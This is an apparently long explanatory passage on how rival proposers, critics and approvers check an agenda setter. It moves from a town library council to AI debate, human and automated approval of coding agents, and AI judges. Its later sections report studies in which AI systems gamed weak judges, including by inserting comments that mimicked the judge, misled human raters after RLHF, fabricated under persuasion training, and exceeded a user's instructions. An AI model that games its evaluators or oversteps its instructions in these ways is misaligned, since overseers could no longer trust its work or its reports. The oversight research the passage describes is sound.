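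A rival who also wants to spend more than the council does helps the council less. The second proposer might be the chair of the Friends of the Library. If she wants $1.3 million, she can undercut a request for $1.4 million and save the council $100,000. If she wants $1.5 million, she prefers $1.4 million to any amount that could beat it, so she proposes nothing and the council saves nothing.

### Final offers

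An arbitrator in a pay dispute can usually award any figure, so the two sides may make extreme demands in the hope that she will split the difference. Under final-offer arbitration, which some American states use for public employees' pay, she must pick one side's figure, so an extreme demand is likely to lose. The two sides, as rival proposers, may still stay far apart if they are unsure what the approver, here the arbitrator, wants.

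Henry Farber showed in 1980 that the two offers stay apart under this rule, because a more extreme offer is less likely to win but worth more to its proposer if it does. If both sides care only about the average result and their uncertainty about the arbitrator's ideal figure follows a bell curve, their offers will be about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the library's two proposers expect the council to want $1 million, and their uncertainty has a standard deviation of $100,000, they will offer about $1.125 million and $875,000. Either is much better for the council than the $1.4 million a single proposer can get.

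New Jersey adopted final-offer arbitration for police and firefighters' pay in 1977, although the two sides could agree to ordinary arbitration instead. Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom reported in 1984 that unions had won about two-thirds of the final-offer cases. They compared these cases with ordinary awards and concluded that the arbitrators weren't favouring the unions, which had probably won more often because their offers were more cautious. So a proposer's record of wins is a poor guide to its power, just as it is when there is only one proposer.

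Final-offer arbitration may not encourage the two sides to settle, either. In a laboratory comparison published in 1992, Ashenfelter and colleagues found that people failed to agree at least as often under it as under conventional arbitration.

### Facts that the council can check

A rival can also reveal evidence that the director would rather hide. In the Sunday opening example, a director with a record of 40 visitors could, by saying nothing, mislead a council that took silence to mean 50. Suppose a taxpayers' group has the same record and opposes Sunday opening. The director will show any figure above 50 and the group will show any figure below it, so the council learns the truth without interpreting silence. If both parties wanted Sunday opening, neither would reveal a record of 40.

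In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a sophisticated approver may not need competition between proposers if she knows which facts matter and what the proposer wants. A second source of evidence is not enough for an approver who lacks that knowledge or sophistication, but competition can make up for what she lacks if the parties' interests are opposed enough that facts unwelcome to one are welcome to another.

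*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when disclosure is expensive, adding a party can leave the approver worse off, because each party may reveal less if it expects the others to reveal more.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

Somebody also has to look for the evidence. Suppose the town plans to build a small branch library. Evidence of high demand would justify a larger one, and evidence of low demand would justify not building one at all. If there is strong evidence on both sides, the town will keep the original plan. The council can't see how hard anyone searches, so it can base rewards only on its final decision.

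If the council promises a neutral investigator a bonus for changing the plan, she will stop once she finds evidence of high demand, because opposing evidence would restore the original plan and lose her the bonus. If the bonus is for keeping the plan, she has no reason to look for anything. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) therefore argued in *Advocates* for hiring two people with opposite aims. One earns a bonus if the branch gets bigger and the other if the town cancels it, so someone searches seriously for evidence on each side. The council either learns more than it would from the neutral investigator or pays less.

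But advocates can make a one-sided case look balanced. In an experiment published in 1973, Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker let law students buy facts about a legal case. Advocates who began with mostly unfavourable facts searched harder, so the evidence they presented made the dispute look closer than it was. A council should ask each advocate how long she searched as well as what she found.

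### Advice that nobody can check

If the council can't verify what proposers tell it, the direction of their biases matters even more. Suppose the director wants a branch 1,000 square feet larger than the council would want. A second librarian who also wants a larger branch has little reason to correct the director's exaggerations, but a finance officer who wants a smaller one has reason to.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, analysed a decision-maker who hears two experts in turn. She never gains from consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always gains if their biases are opposite. Even then she doesn't learn everything from one statement each, but she can if the experts can rebut each other.

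Experts can also be useful if each disagrees with the council about something different. Suppose the council must set a branch's size and opening hours. The director wants a bigger branch than the council does but agrees about the hours. The staff representative wants shorter hours but agrees about the size. The council can ask the director about the hours and the representative about the size, and neither has a reason to lie. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that an approver can usually learn everything this way when a decision has several dimensions, however large the conflicts of interest. In the simplest version, with two dimensions, the experts must not want to move the decision in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions.

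The method is harder to use if the facts are related. If busy branches need both more space and longer hours, what the director says about hours also affects the size of the branch the council builds, so she may exaggerate after all. Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin described this kind of spillover in 2007.

Laboratory experiments suggest that competition helps, but usually less than theory predicts. Ernest Lai, Wooyoung Lim and Joseph Wang (2015) tested a simple version of Battaglini's idea and found that receivers learned more from two senders than from one. Emanuel Vespa and Alistair Wilson (2016) found that receivers in a richer version usually learned only part of the truth. In an experiment by Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins (2008), competing experts told the truth often enough to improve jurors' decisions, and were truthful more often when they faced penalties for lying. But the benefits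 of competition may not last. In Minozzi and Woon's experiment, described earlier, two competing senders exaggerated more with practice.

### Letting rivals test each other's proposals

Rivals who choose what to test may reveal less than they would if they cooperated. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two companies whose drugs each have a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company can publish a test showing which patients its drug will help, or publish nothing.

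| | Company 1's share of patients | Company 2's share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes a test | 25% | 25% |
| Only company 1 publishes | 20% | 40% |
| Both publish | 34% | 34% |

Both companies sell more if both publish than if neither does, but each does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does. A company that publishes loses the patients its drug won't help, and many of them buy the untested drug instead. So neither publishes, although both would if they were maximising their joint sales.

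The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug. Each then gains by showing which patients its rival's drug won't help, and the patients can learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that rivals never reveal less when they compete than when they collude, whatever their interests, if each could alone reveal as much as all of them together. Their proof assumes that tests are free and public and that nobody can obscure a rival's result with useless information. Two architects competing to design a branch for the library should therefore be able to commission checks on each other's estimates.

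Having many rivals can also help when each can test only its own proposal. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models proposers who compete for one approver and choose how much to reveal. Each reveals more as the number of rivals rises, and with infinitely many rivals they reveal everything.

### How rivalry breaks down

Rivals who deal with each other regularly may stop competing. The finance officer might let the director's $1.4 million proposal pass in return for her support for a new accounting system. The council should be suspicious if the officer's counter-offers always lose by a wide margin or stop altogether. Such a deal is less likely with a rival from outside the town hall, who has less to trade.

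Two proposers can also make the same mistake. Suppose each notices 70% of a plan's serious flaws. If their oversights are independent, both miss only 9% of the flaws. If they rely on the same consultant's forecast and overlook the same flaws, both miss 30%, and the council may take their agreement as confirmation. Two AI systems may have this problem even if different companies made them.

A rival without enough resources can make a bad proposal look better than it is. A residents' group that meets on Sunday evenings can't match a director with ten staff, and its two-page reply may lead the council to think there are few good objections. The council can partly correct this by giving the group the library's records and paying for some expert help.

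Finally, the council may not be able to judge the dispute. If two engineers disagree about whether a roof will hold, councillors may believe the more confident one. This problem is central to proposals to use debate to supervise AI.

### Debates between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue in front of a human judge. They suggested that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one system gives a false answer to a long calculation, at least one step must be wrong. Its opponent can point to that step, then to ever smaller errors within it until the judge faces a question simple enough to check. In theory, with perfect play, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle any problem a computer could solve with a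 modest amount of memory, even if the computer would need an enormous amount of time.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a simple program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two AI debaters chose them.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for different answers and could quote passages. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate or the story. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

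These judges may have done well mainly because the debaters showed them parts of the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried tasks such as mathematics and coding, where weaker AI judges could see the whole question. Debate generally beat consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. But when the judges could see everything the debaters could, they didn't consistently do better with a debate than by answering alone.

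Consultancy is also a weak baseline to compare debate against, because the adviser typically has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier evidence that stronger advisers made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more. That is a good reason to be cautious about relying on one persuasive proposer, but it doesn't show that debate is better than an adviser who can choose which answer to defend.

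More recent experiments with people found modest benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates raised judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it slightly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose obscure scientific topics and recruited people so that about half began with a false belief. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With consultancy, it changed from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but judges were choosing between two answers, so their final accuracy was still not much better than guessing.

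*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway the judge. In the study, 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the tricks had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The tricks might also cancel out if both sides used them, although the judge would then have a worse debate to read.

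Adding a critic doesn't always help an AI judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI system propose solutions to coding and logic problems while a copy of it, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker system then judged the solution. In three of five pairings, the critic substantially improved the judge's verdicts, mainly by helping it reject wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked solutions less often when it had the critic's opinion. In one of these pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic and in 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the results suggest testing both the critic's skill and whether the judge still checks solutions itself before relying on either.

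In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train an AI system instead of only to judge its answers. The system solved mathematics problems and earned a reward when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. Without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. Accuracy held up when another copy of the system acted as a critic, earning a reward for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward depended on the true answer.

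The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it rarely did so by the end of training, because it was rewarded only for winning. Wells and colleagues (2026) used easier problems and found that accuracy rose but that the critic increasingly won with false objections. Debate can therefore make a weak judge harder to fool, but only if someone keeps the contest balanced. Mathematical answers are also easy to verify, and nobody yet knows whether debate also helps with questions such as how a town should spend its money.

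### Choosing a form of competition

A second complete draft gives the council the most protection, because it provides another option as well as another opinion. But it is expensive, because someone has to learn enough about the library to write a workable budget, and a rival whose drafts always lose may stop trying. The council could pay for a second draft only for rare, large decisions such as a new building, and pay the author even if the draft loses.

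An appointed critic takes much less work than a rival proposer. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a longer debate, so the council may need only one short written objection to each major proposal. But the critic doesn't give the council another option. Even if she proves that $1.4 million is too much, the council must still choose between $1.4 million and $600,000. And if she gains only when the council rejects a plan, she will object to good ones, so the council should judge her partly on whether her objections turn out to be right.

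A right to amend does provide the missing option, since any councillor can then propose spending $1 million. It requires no second expert, but it can discourage the director from studying a question or raising it at all. The council might therefore allow amendments to the total, which councillors understand, and use a critic for technical details.

A petition lets residents put their own proposal to the council, which matters most when the councillors and the director agree with each other but not with the public. The threat of a petition may restrain the director, but only partly. If residents will collect signatures only to save the town more than $150,000, she can safely ask for $1.15 million when they and the council want $1 million. In 1996, Elisabeth Gerber found that laws on parental consent for teenagers' abortions were closer to what voters wanted in American states with citizens'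 initiatives than in states without them. The same year, Edward Lascher and colleagues studied a wider range of policies and found no such advantage. A low signature threshold makes the threat more credible, but it also lets small, well-organised groups take up the council's time.

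## What a human's approval of AI drafts guarantees

In many workplaces, an AI system now proposes and a person approves. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands on a developer's computer, often asking her permission first. She can refuse anything it proposes, but how much this protects her depends on what she can see and what she could do without the agent.

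### What a veto secures

Suppose the library's web developer asks a coding agent to add a page where residents can reserve books. If she can judge what each change would do, and refuses any she thinks is worse than leaving the website alone, the result is at least as good, by her own standards, as refusing everything. This protection is useful if the website works tolerably without the page.

A reviewer's approval of an AI agent's draft doesn't guarantee that the draft is the best one available. For example, the agent might propose a web page that takes residents through five screens. The reviewer approves it because it is better than no page, although she would have preferred a version with two screens. She can ask for changes, but only if she thinks of a better version.

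A veto also doesn't protect a reviewer from errors she can't see. Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 changes, of which 95 save her ten minutes each and five each do damage that takes five hours to repair. If she approves all the good changes, she has to catch at least two of the five bad ones to be better off than without the agent. If she spends two minutes reviewing each change, she has to catch at least three.

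Her alternative to approving may also get worse over time. At first she could build the page herself in three days, so she would refuse a draft that needed four days of repairs. After two years of approving drafts, she no longer knows the code well and would need ten days to build the page, so she now accepts the same draft. As in the setter model, a worse reversion point has enlarged the set of drafts she will accept, though nobody intended it.

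Some early evidence suggests that people lose skills in this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents did better on their first tasks but understood the code less well. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) warns that students who rely heavily on AI may become less able to plan and choose when they have less support, but adds that evidence is still accumulating. Neither source shows how much skill an experienced developer would lose.

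Finally, a series of approvals can end badly even if each step looks acceptable. A majority cycle can lead a committee to a result that all its members dislike. This can't happen to one person who has consistent preferences and judges each step by the state it leaves the whole project in, but a permission prompt usually shows only the next step. Forty additions that each slow the website by a tenth of a second may seem harmless one at a time, but together they add four seconds to residents' wait.

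*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. To measure the benefit of better approval prompts, the researchers showed each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked them to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests.

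| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt, so a one-sentence summary may not be enough in those cases.

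### Designs that rest on approval

K. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) suggests controlling advanced AI by dividing up work that people might otherwise hand to a single powerful agent. Some systems would draft alternative plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, and further systems would carry it out within fixed budgets and under supervision. This would give people rival proposals as well as a veto, but they would still need to understand how the plans differ, and systems with similar training might all overlook the same flaw.

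Paul Christiano's *Approval-directed agents* (2014) describes a different design, in which an agent takes the action it expects its overseer would rate most highly after long consideration, rather than one she would merely accept. She doesn't have to review every action. But the result can be only as good as her judgement. If she would overlook a harm even after long thought, the agent has no reason to avoid it. Christiano suggested that AI assistants could help her evaluate actions.

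### What developers approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the individual requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Plans also give users more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most permission prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command text, while plans and previews of edits are much more informative.

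Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate, the library's developer would catch, on average, fewer than one of her five harmful changes.

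Anthropic's automated check, an AI system that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it allowed one that the tester had rejected.

Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. In August 2026 it made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same for most of its other apps. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if the command did damage, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. It is harder to explain this way why they refused less often as long sessions went on, because they had little at stake early in a session too.

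False alarms matter too, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, a rough estimate given so few cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

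An independent experiment found that people were more watchful, but far from reliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. Some approvals were reasonable, since one of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third of these participants let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet. Participants felt in control whichever permission system they used, including the one that stopped the fewest unrequested actions.

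These people may have caught more than Anthropic's testers did because problems were common and the prompts described each action in plain language. In Anthropic's test, one dangerous command appeared among dozens of routine ones. Problems are probably closer to that rare in real work, so experiments with many planted problems may overestimate how well approval works.

### Doctors who check drafted replies

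Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which doctors then edit and send. Doctors can miss serious errors in these drafts, even though they are experts and can change every word. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which had serious errors. One draft misidentified a child's dangerous complication of diabetes as a stomach bug, and only five doctors noticed.

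PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested 20 doctors on AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed two-thirds of them. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and only one doctor corrected all four. 90% said they trusted the drafts. The sample was small, no real patient was at risk, and the reported results don't include a comparison with replies doctors wrote unaided.

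Doctors in real clinics seem to be more selective. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in pilot projects clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. But an edit doesn't show that the doctor checked the medical advice, since she may only have shortened the message.

Careful checking can also use up the time the drafts were supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. A hospital that introduces drafts to save time therefore gives its doctors a reason to check less.

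### Training a system to win approval

Human approval can also shape what an AI system proposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the system to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve some wrong answers, the system may learn to produce more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether human approval tracks correctness, using questions about long stories and programming problems. Human judges had three minutes to assess each story answer and ten minutes for each program. Training the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised the judges' approval rate by 14 percentage points for programs and by 6 or 9 points for story answers, depending on the version, but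 hardly improved the model's accuracy. The judges also approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 points for stories and 18 for programs.

Later work casts doubt on the story results. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The model that predicted the ratings never received the stories. The system could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and it learned to sound correct instead. When the critics fixed these faults in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human judging or correct the programming experiment, which had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

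The critics agree that training for approval gives a system an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found substantially more misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, after training that rewarded a model only for changing people's beliefs. Training that also rewarded acceptable methods, with better guidance and a better starting model, produced a model that was more persuasive and better behaved.

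So the danger depends on whether the people or models rating the answers can tell right ones from wrong ones. A rising approval rate doesn't show that they can, so the developer should also count the faults she later finds in work she approved. If approvals rise and the number of faults doesn't fall, the agent may only be getting better at making its work look right.

### What European law requires

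Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

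These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Ordinary coding agents mostly fall outside the high-risk category.

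Article 14 covers what the overseer understands as well as her right to refuse, but it sets no minimum share of errors that she must catch. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation had training and authority and could rewrite any draft, yet most still missed the errors. An organisation will have to test its oversight to know whether it works.

### Auditing a coding agent

The library's developer can examine her own arrangement with the nine questions that apply to the director and the council.

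1. What follows a refusal? If she refuses one edit, the website stays as it was and the agent usually tries another way. If she refuses the whole job, she has to build the page herself, so she should write part of each project by hand and notice whether this is taking her longer. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that tools distinguish between refusing an action and refusing an entire approach. Otherwise the agent may return with a variation on what she has just rejected.

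2. How many must agree? Often only she does. A second reviewer may not help much if each relies on the other. Salerno and colleagues cite a finding that teams accepted code co-written with AI faster and with fewer comments than code written only by people, although those changes may have been simpler. She should ask a colleague to take responsibility for checking specific risks, such as anything that affects residents' records.

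3. Who orders the votes? The agent chooses each step after seeing her last answer. She should therefore approve a plan before it starts. At the end, she should compare the finished website with the original and be willing to keep the original.

4. What does the proposer never propose? The agent may never mention that the library could use an existing reservation system, so she should ask which approaches it considered and why it dropped them. Some actions also run without anyone's approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project folder bypass even the automated check, because developers can review and undo them later. By June 2026, about half of the people using its command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. She should read through her own rules regularly and delete the broad ones.

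5. Who knows more? The agent may have read more of the code that day, but she knows that many families share one library card. Too many prompts can leave her with no time to use what she knows. She should pick a few finished changes at random and investigate them thoroughly. A colleague could also slip in an occasional dummy request that she ought to refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers, to measure how often her veto works.

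6. What evidence does the proposer show? A coding agent often writes the tests for its own code and then reports that the code passed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some faulty programs passed every test that the judges had thought to write. She should write her own tests before the agent starts, keep a few of them out of its reach, and read the results directly. She should also look at the code before reading the agent's explanation. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its automated check so that they can't sway it, and found that the check caught fewer unauthorised actions when it could read them along with the output of Claude's commands.

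7. How does the proposer lay out the options? Many prompts show a command without saying what it will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counted 31 cases of such uninformative prompts among 290 reports about agents and files, and 80 in which users had switched the prompts off. Each prompt should describe the effect in plain words and say whether she can undo it. The software also shouldn't treat a run of approvals as a lasting preference, because Salerno and colleagues point out that she may just be tired.

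8. Who writes the text? The agent writes the code, the settings and the messages that residents see. It might decide to store everyone's borrowing history indefinitely, though nobody asked for that. She should write the instructions herself, without an assistant whose suggestions could sway her, and include a few test cases. The agent can then link each part of its work to an instruction, and she can ask the library's staff about anything left over.

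9. Can anyone else propose? She can write her own version or ask another agent for one, ideally from a different company, since a copy of the first agent is likely to repeat its mistakes. A complete second draft is worth the trouble for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how the website stores residents' records. For the rest, a short critique from a second system may be enough.

She should also decide which actions need her approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that a system that asks for approval five times can protect the reviewer better than one that asks 300 times. Limits on the agent can replace many of these requests, just as a limit on floor space can spare the council from reviewing every plan for a branch. She could let the agent work freely on a copy of the website, bar it from the live site and residents' records,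 and require her approval only for the plan, the finished version and anything she can't undo.

People tend to avoid setting firm limits. When Yan let participants write their own rules, they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, rather than "allow" or "never". They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them for approval. A developer who already knows she would always refuse something should forbid it before the agent starts.

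## When the approver is another AI

The library's web developer could let a second AI system approve the coding agent's routine changes. This reviewer can read every line of every change and apply the same written criteria to each one. In Anthropic's test, the automated check was as reliable late in a session as early on. But the order in which proposals arrive can influence an AI reviewer too, and it may overlook the same mistakes that the agent makes.

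### Taking the first offer

A rival proposer protects an approver only if the approver compares the offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied how AI buyers compare offers in a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI assistants shopped for customers, and other AI agents represented the businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The assistants could search, exchange messages and pay for a proposal, and their instructions were to meet every requirement at the lowest price. The researchers ran the market with restaurants and with contractors, using models that included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several smaller open-weight models.

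Bansal and colleagues found that the order in which proposals arrived strongly affected which one AI assistants accepted, while the order of search results had little effect on the stronger models. Depending on the model and the market, assistants accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though the advantage was smaller with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the model accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

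Taking the first acceptable offer is reasonable if the others are unlikely to be better, but an assistant looking for the lowest price can't know that without waiting. If it doesn't wait, the fastest business has almost the power of an agenda setter, because its rivals' proposals arrive after the decision. Similarly, if an AI system approved the library director's $1.4 million budget before the finance officer had replied, the officer's right to propose would have no effect.

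No direct replication seems to have appeared, but later studies have tested related behaviour. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels listed together, and repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five small models picked the hotel listed first 88–100% of the time. The other 23 did so at most 81% of the time, and nearly all of them took price into account. This suggests that a capable model can compare offers if it sees them together, although choosing from a list is simpler than shopping in a market.

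An early offer can also influence a decision without being accepted. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the opening offer in a simulated market became an anchor for later AI traders, even those on the opposing side who had no need to respond to it. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an AI seller that pursued one buyer because his opening bid of $10.50 was slightly higher than the others. It never approached another buyer who could have paid $40.11. After training, the seller tried all three buyers before settling on one.

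The simplest remedy is for the software to hold all proposals until a deadline, then give them to the reviewer in random order.

### Biases of AI judges

Researchers often use an AI model to judge which of two answers is better. To test whether the order of the answers affects its choice, they show the model each pair twice, once in each order.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgments. An unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of this, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Yet Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a reviewer can be very consistent and still be wrong because it favours one position.

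The direction and size of the bias can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second of two answers in *BayesJudge* (2026), but it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test, but in *BayesJudge* its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and in 794 of these it chose whichever answer came second.

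A developer therefore can't correct for a bias by measuring it once. She can show the reviewer the options in both orders every time and treat a changed verdict as a tie, but this may leave few clear verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the order reversed 55.4% of verdicts by judges from four older open-weight model families, compared with the 50% expected if judges chose at random.

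AI judges' preference for longer answers seems to matter less than it used to. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they tested ordinary answers, whose writers were not trying to win over the judge scoring them, unlike the long-winded critic in the debate training described earlier.

Evidence that judges favour their own writing is harder to interpret, because a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same model's answers. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same model family (one developer's series of models) than from other judges. Familiar wording may explain much of this difference. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for that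 reduced the measured difference by 61%.

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answers with equally inferior ones from other models. Only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning on average, compared with about 32% for other models' inferior answers. Most of the apparent favouritism was poor judgement on questions the model found hard, though either cause leads the reviewer to approve inferior answers.

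### When the reviewer shares the proposer's mistakes

Suppose the coding agent makes a mistake in 100 of 1,000 changes. If the reviewer misses 10% of these mistakes, for reasons unrelated to why the agent made them, 10 faulty changes get through. If it misses half of them because whatever caused the agent's mistakes also affects the reviewer, 50 get through.

These could be the same reviewer in two different tests. Suppose the agent and the reviewer both assume that every library card belongs to one person, when many families share a card. The reviewer misses every mistake that comes from a shared assumption like this, and 10% of the rest. If four in nine of the agent's mistakes are of the shared kind, the reviewer misses half overall. But if the developer tests it with mistakes she invented herself, the test may include none of the shared kind, and the reviewer will seem to catch 90%. Anthropic's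 89% also comes from commands researchers planted, so it is weak evidence of how well the check catches mistakes it has in common with the coding agent.

Adding a second reviewer with the same assumptions as the first only reduces the faulty changes that get through from 5% to about 4.5%. A second reviewer that missed 10% of mistakes, independently of the first, would reduce them to 0.5%.

The overlap between two models' mistakes is hard to see from how often they agree, since two good models agree mostly because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, that corrects for this:

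CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

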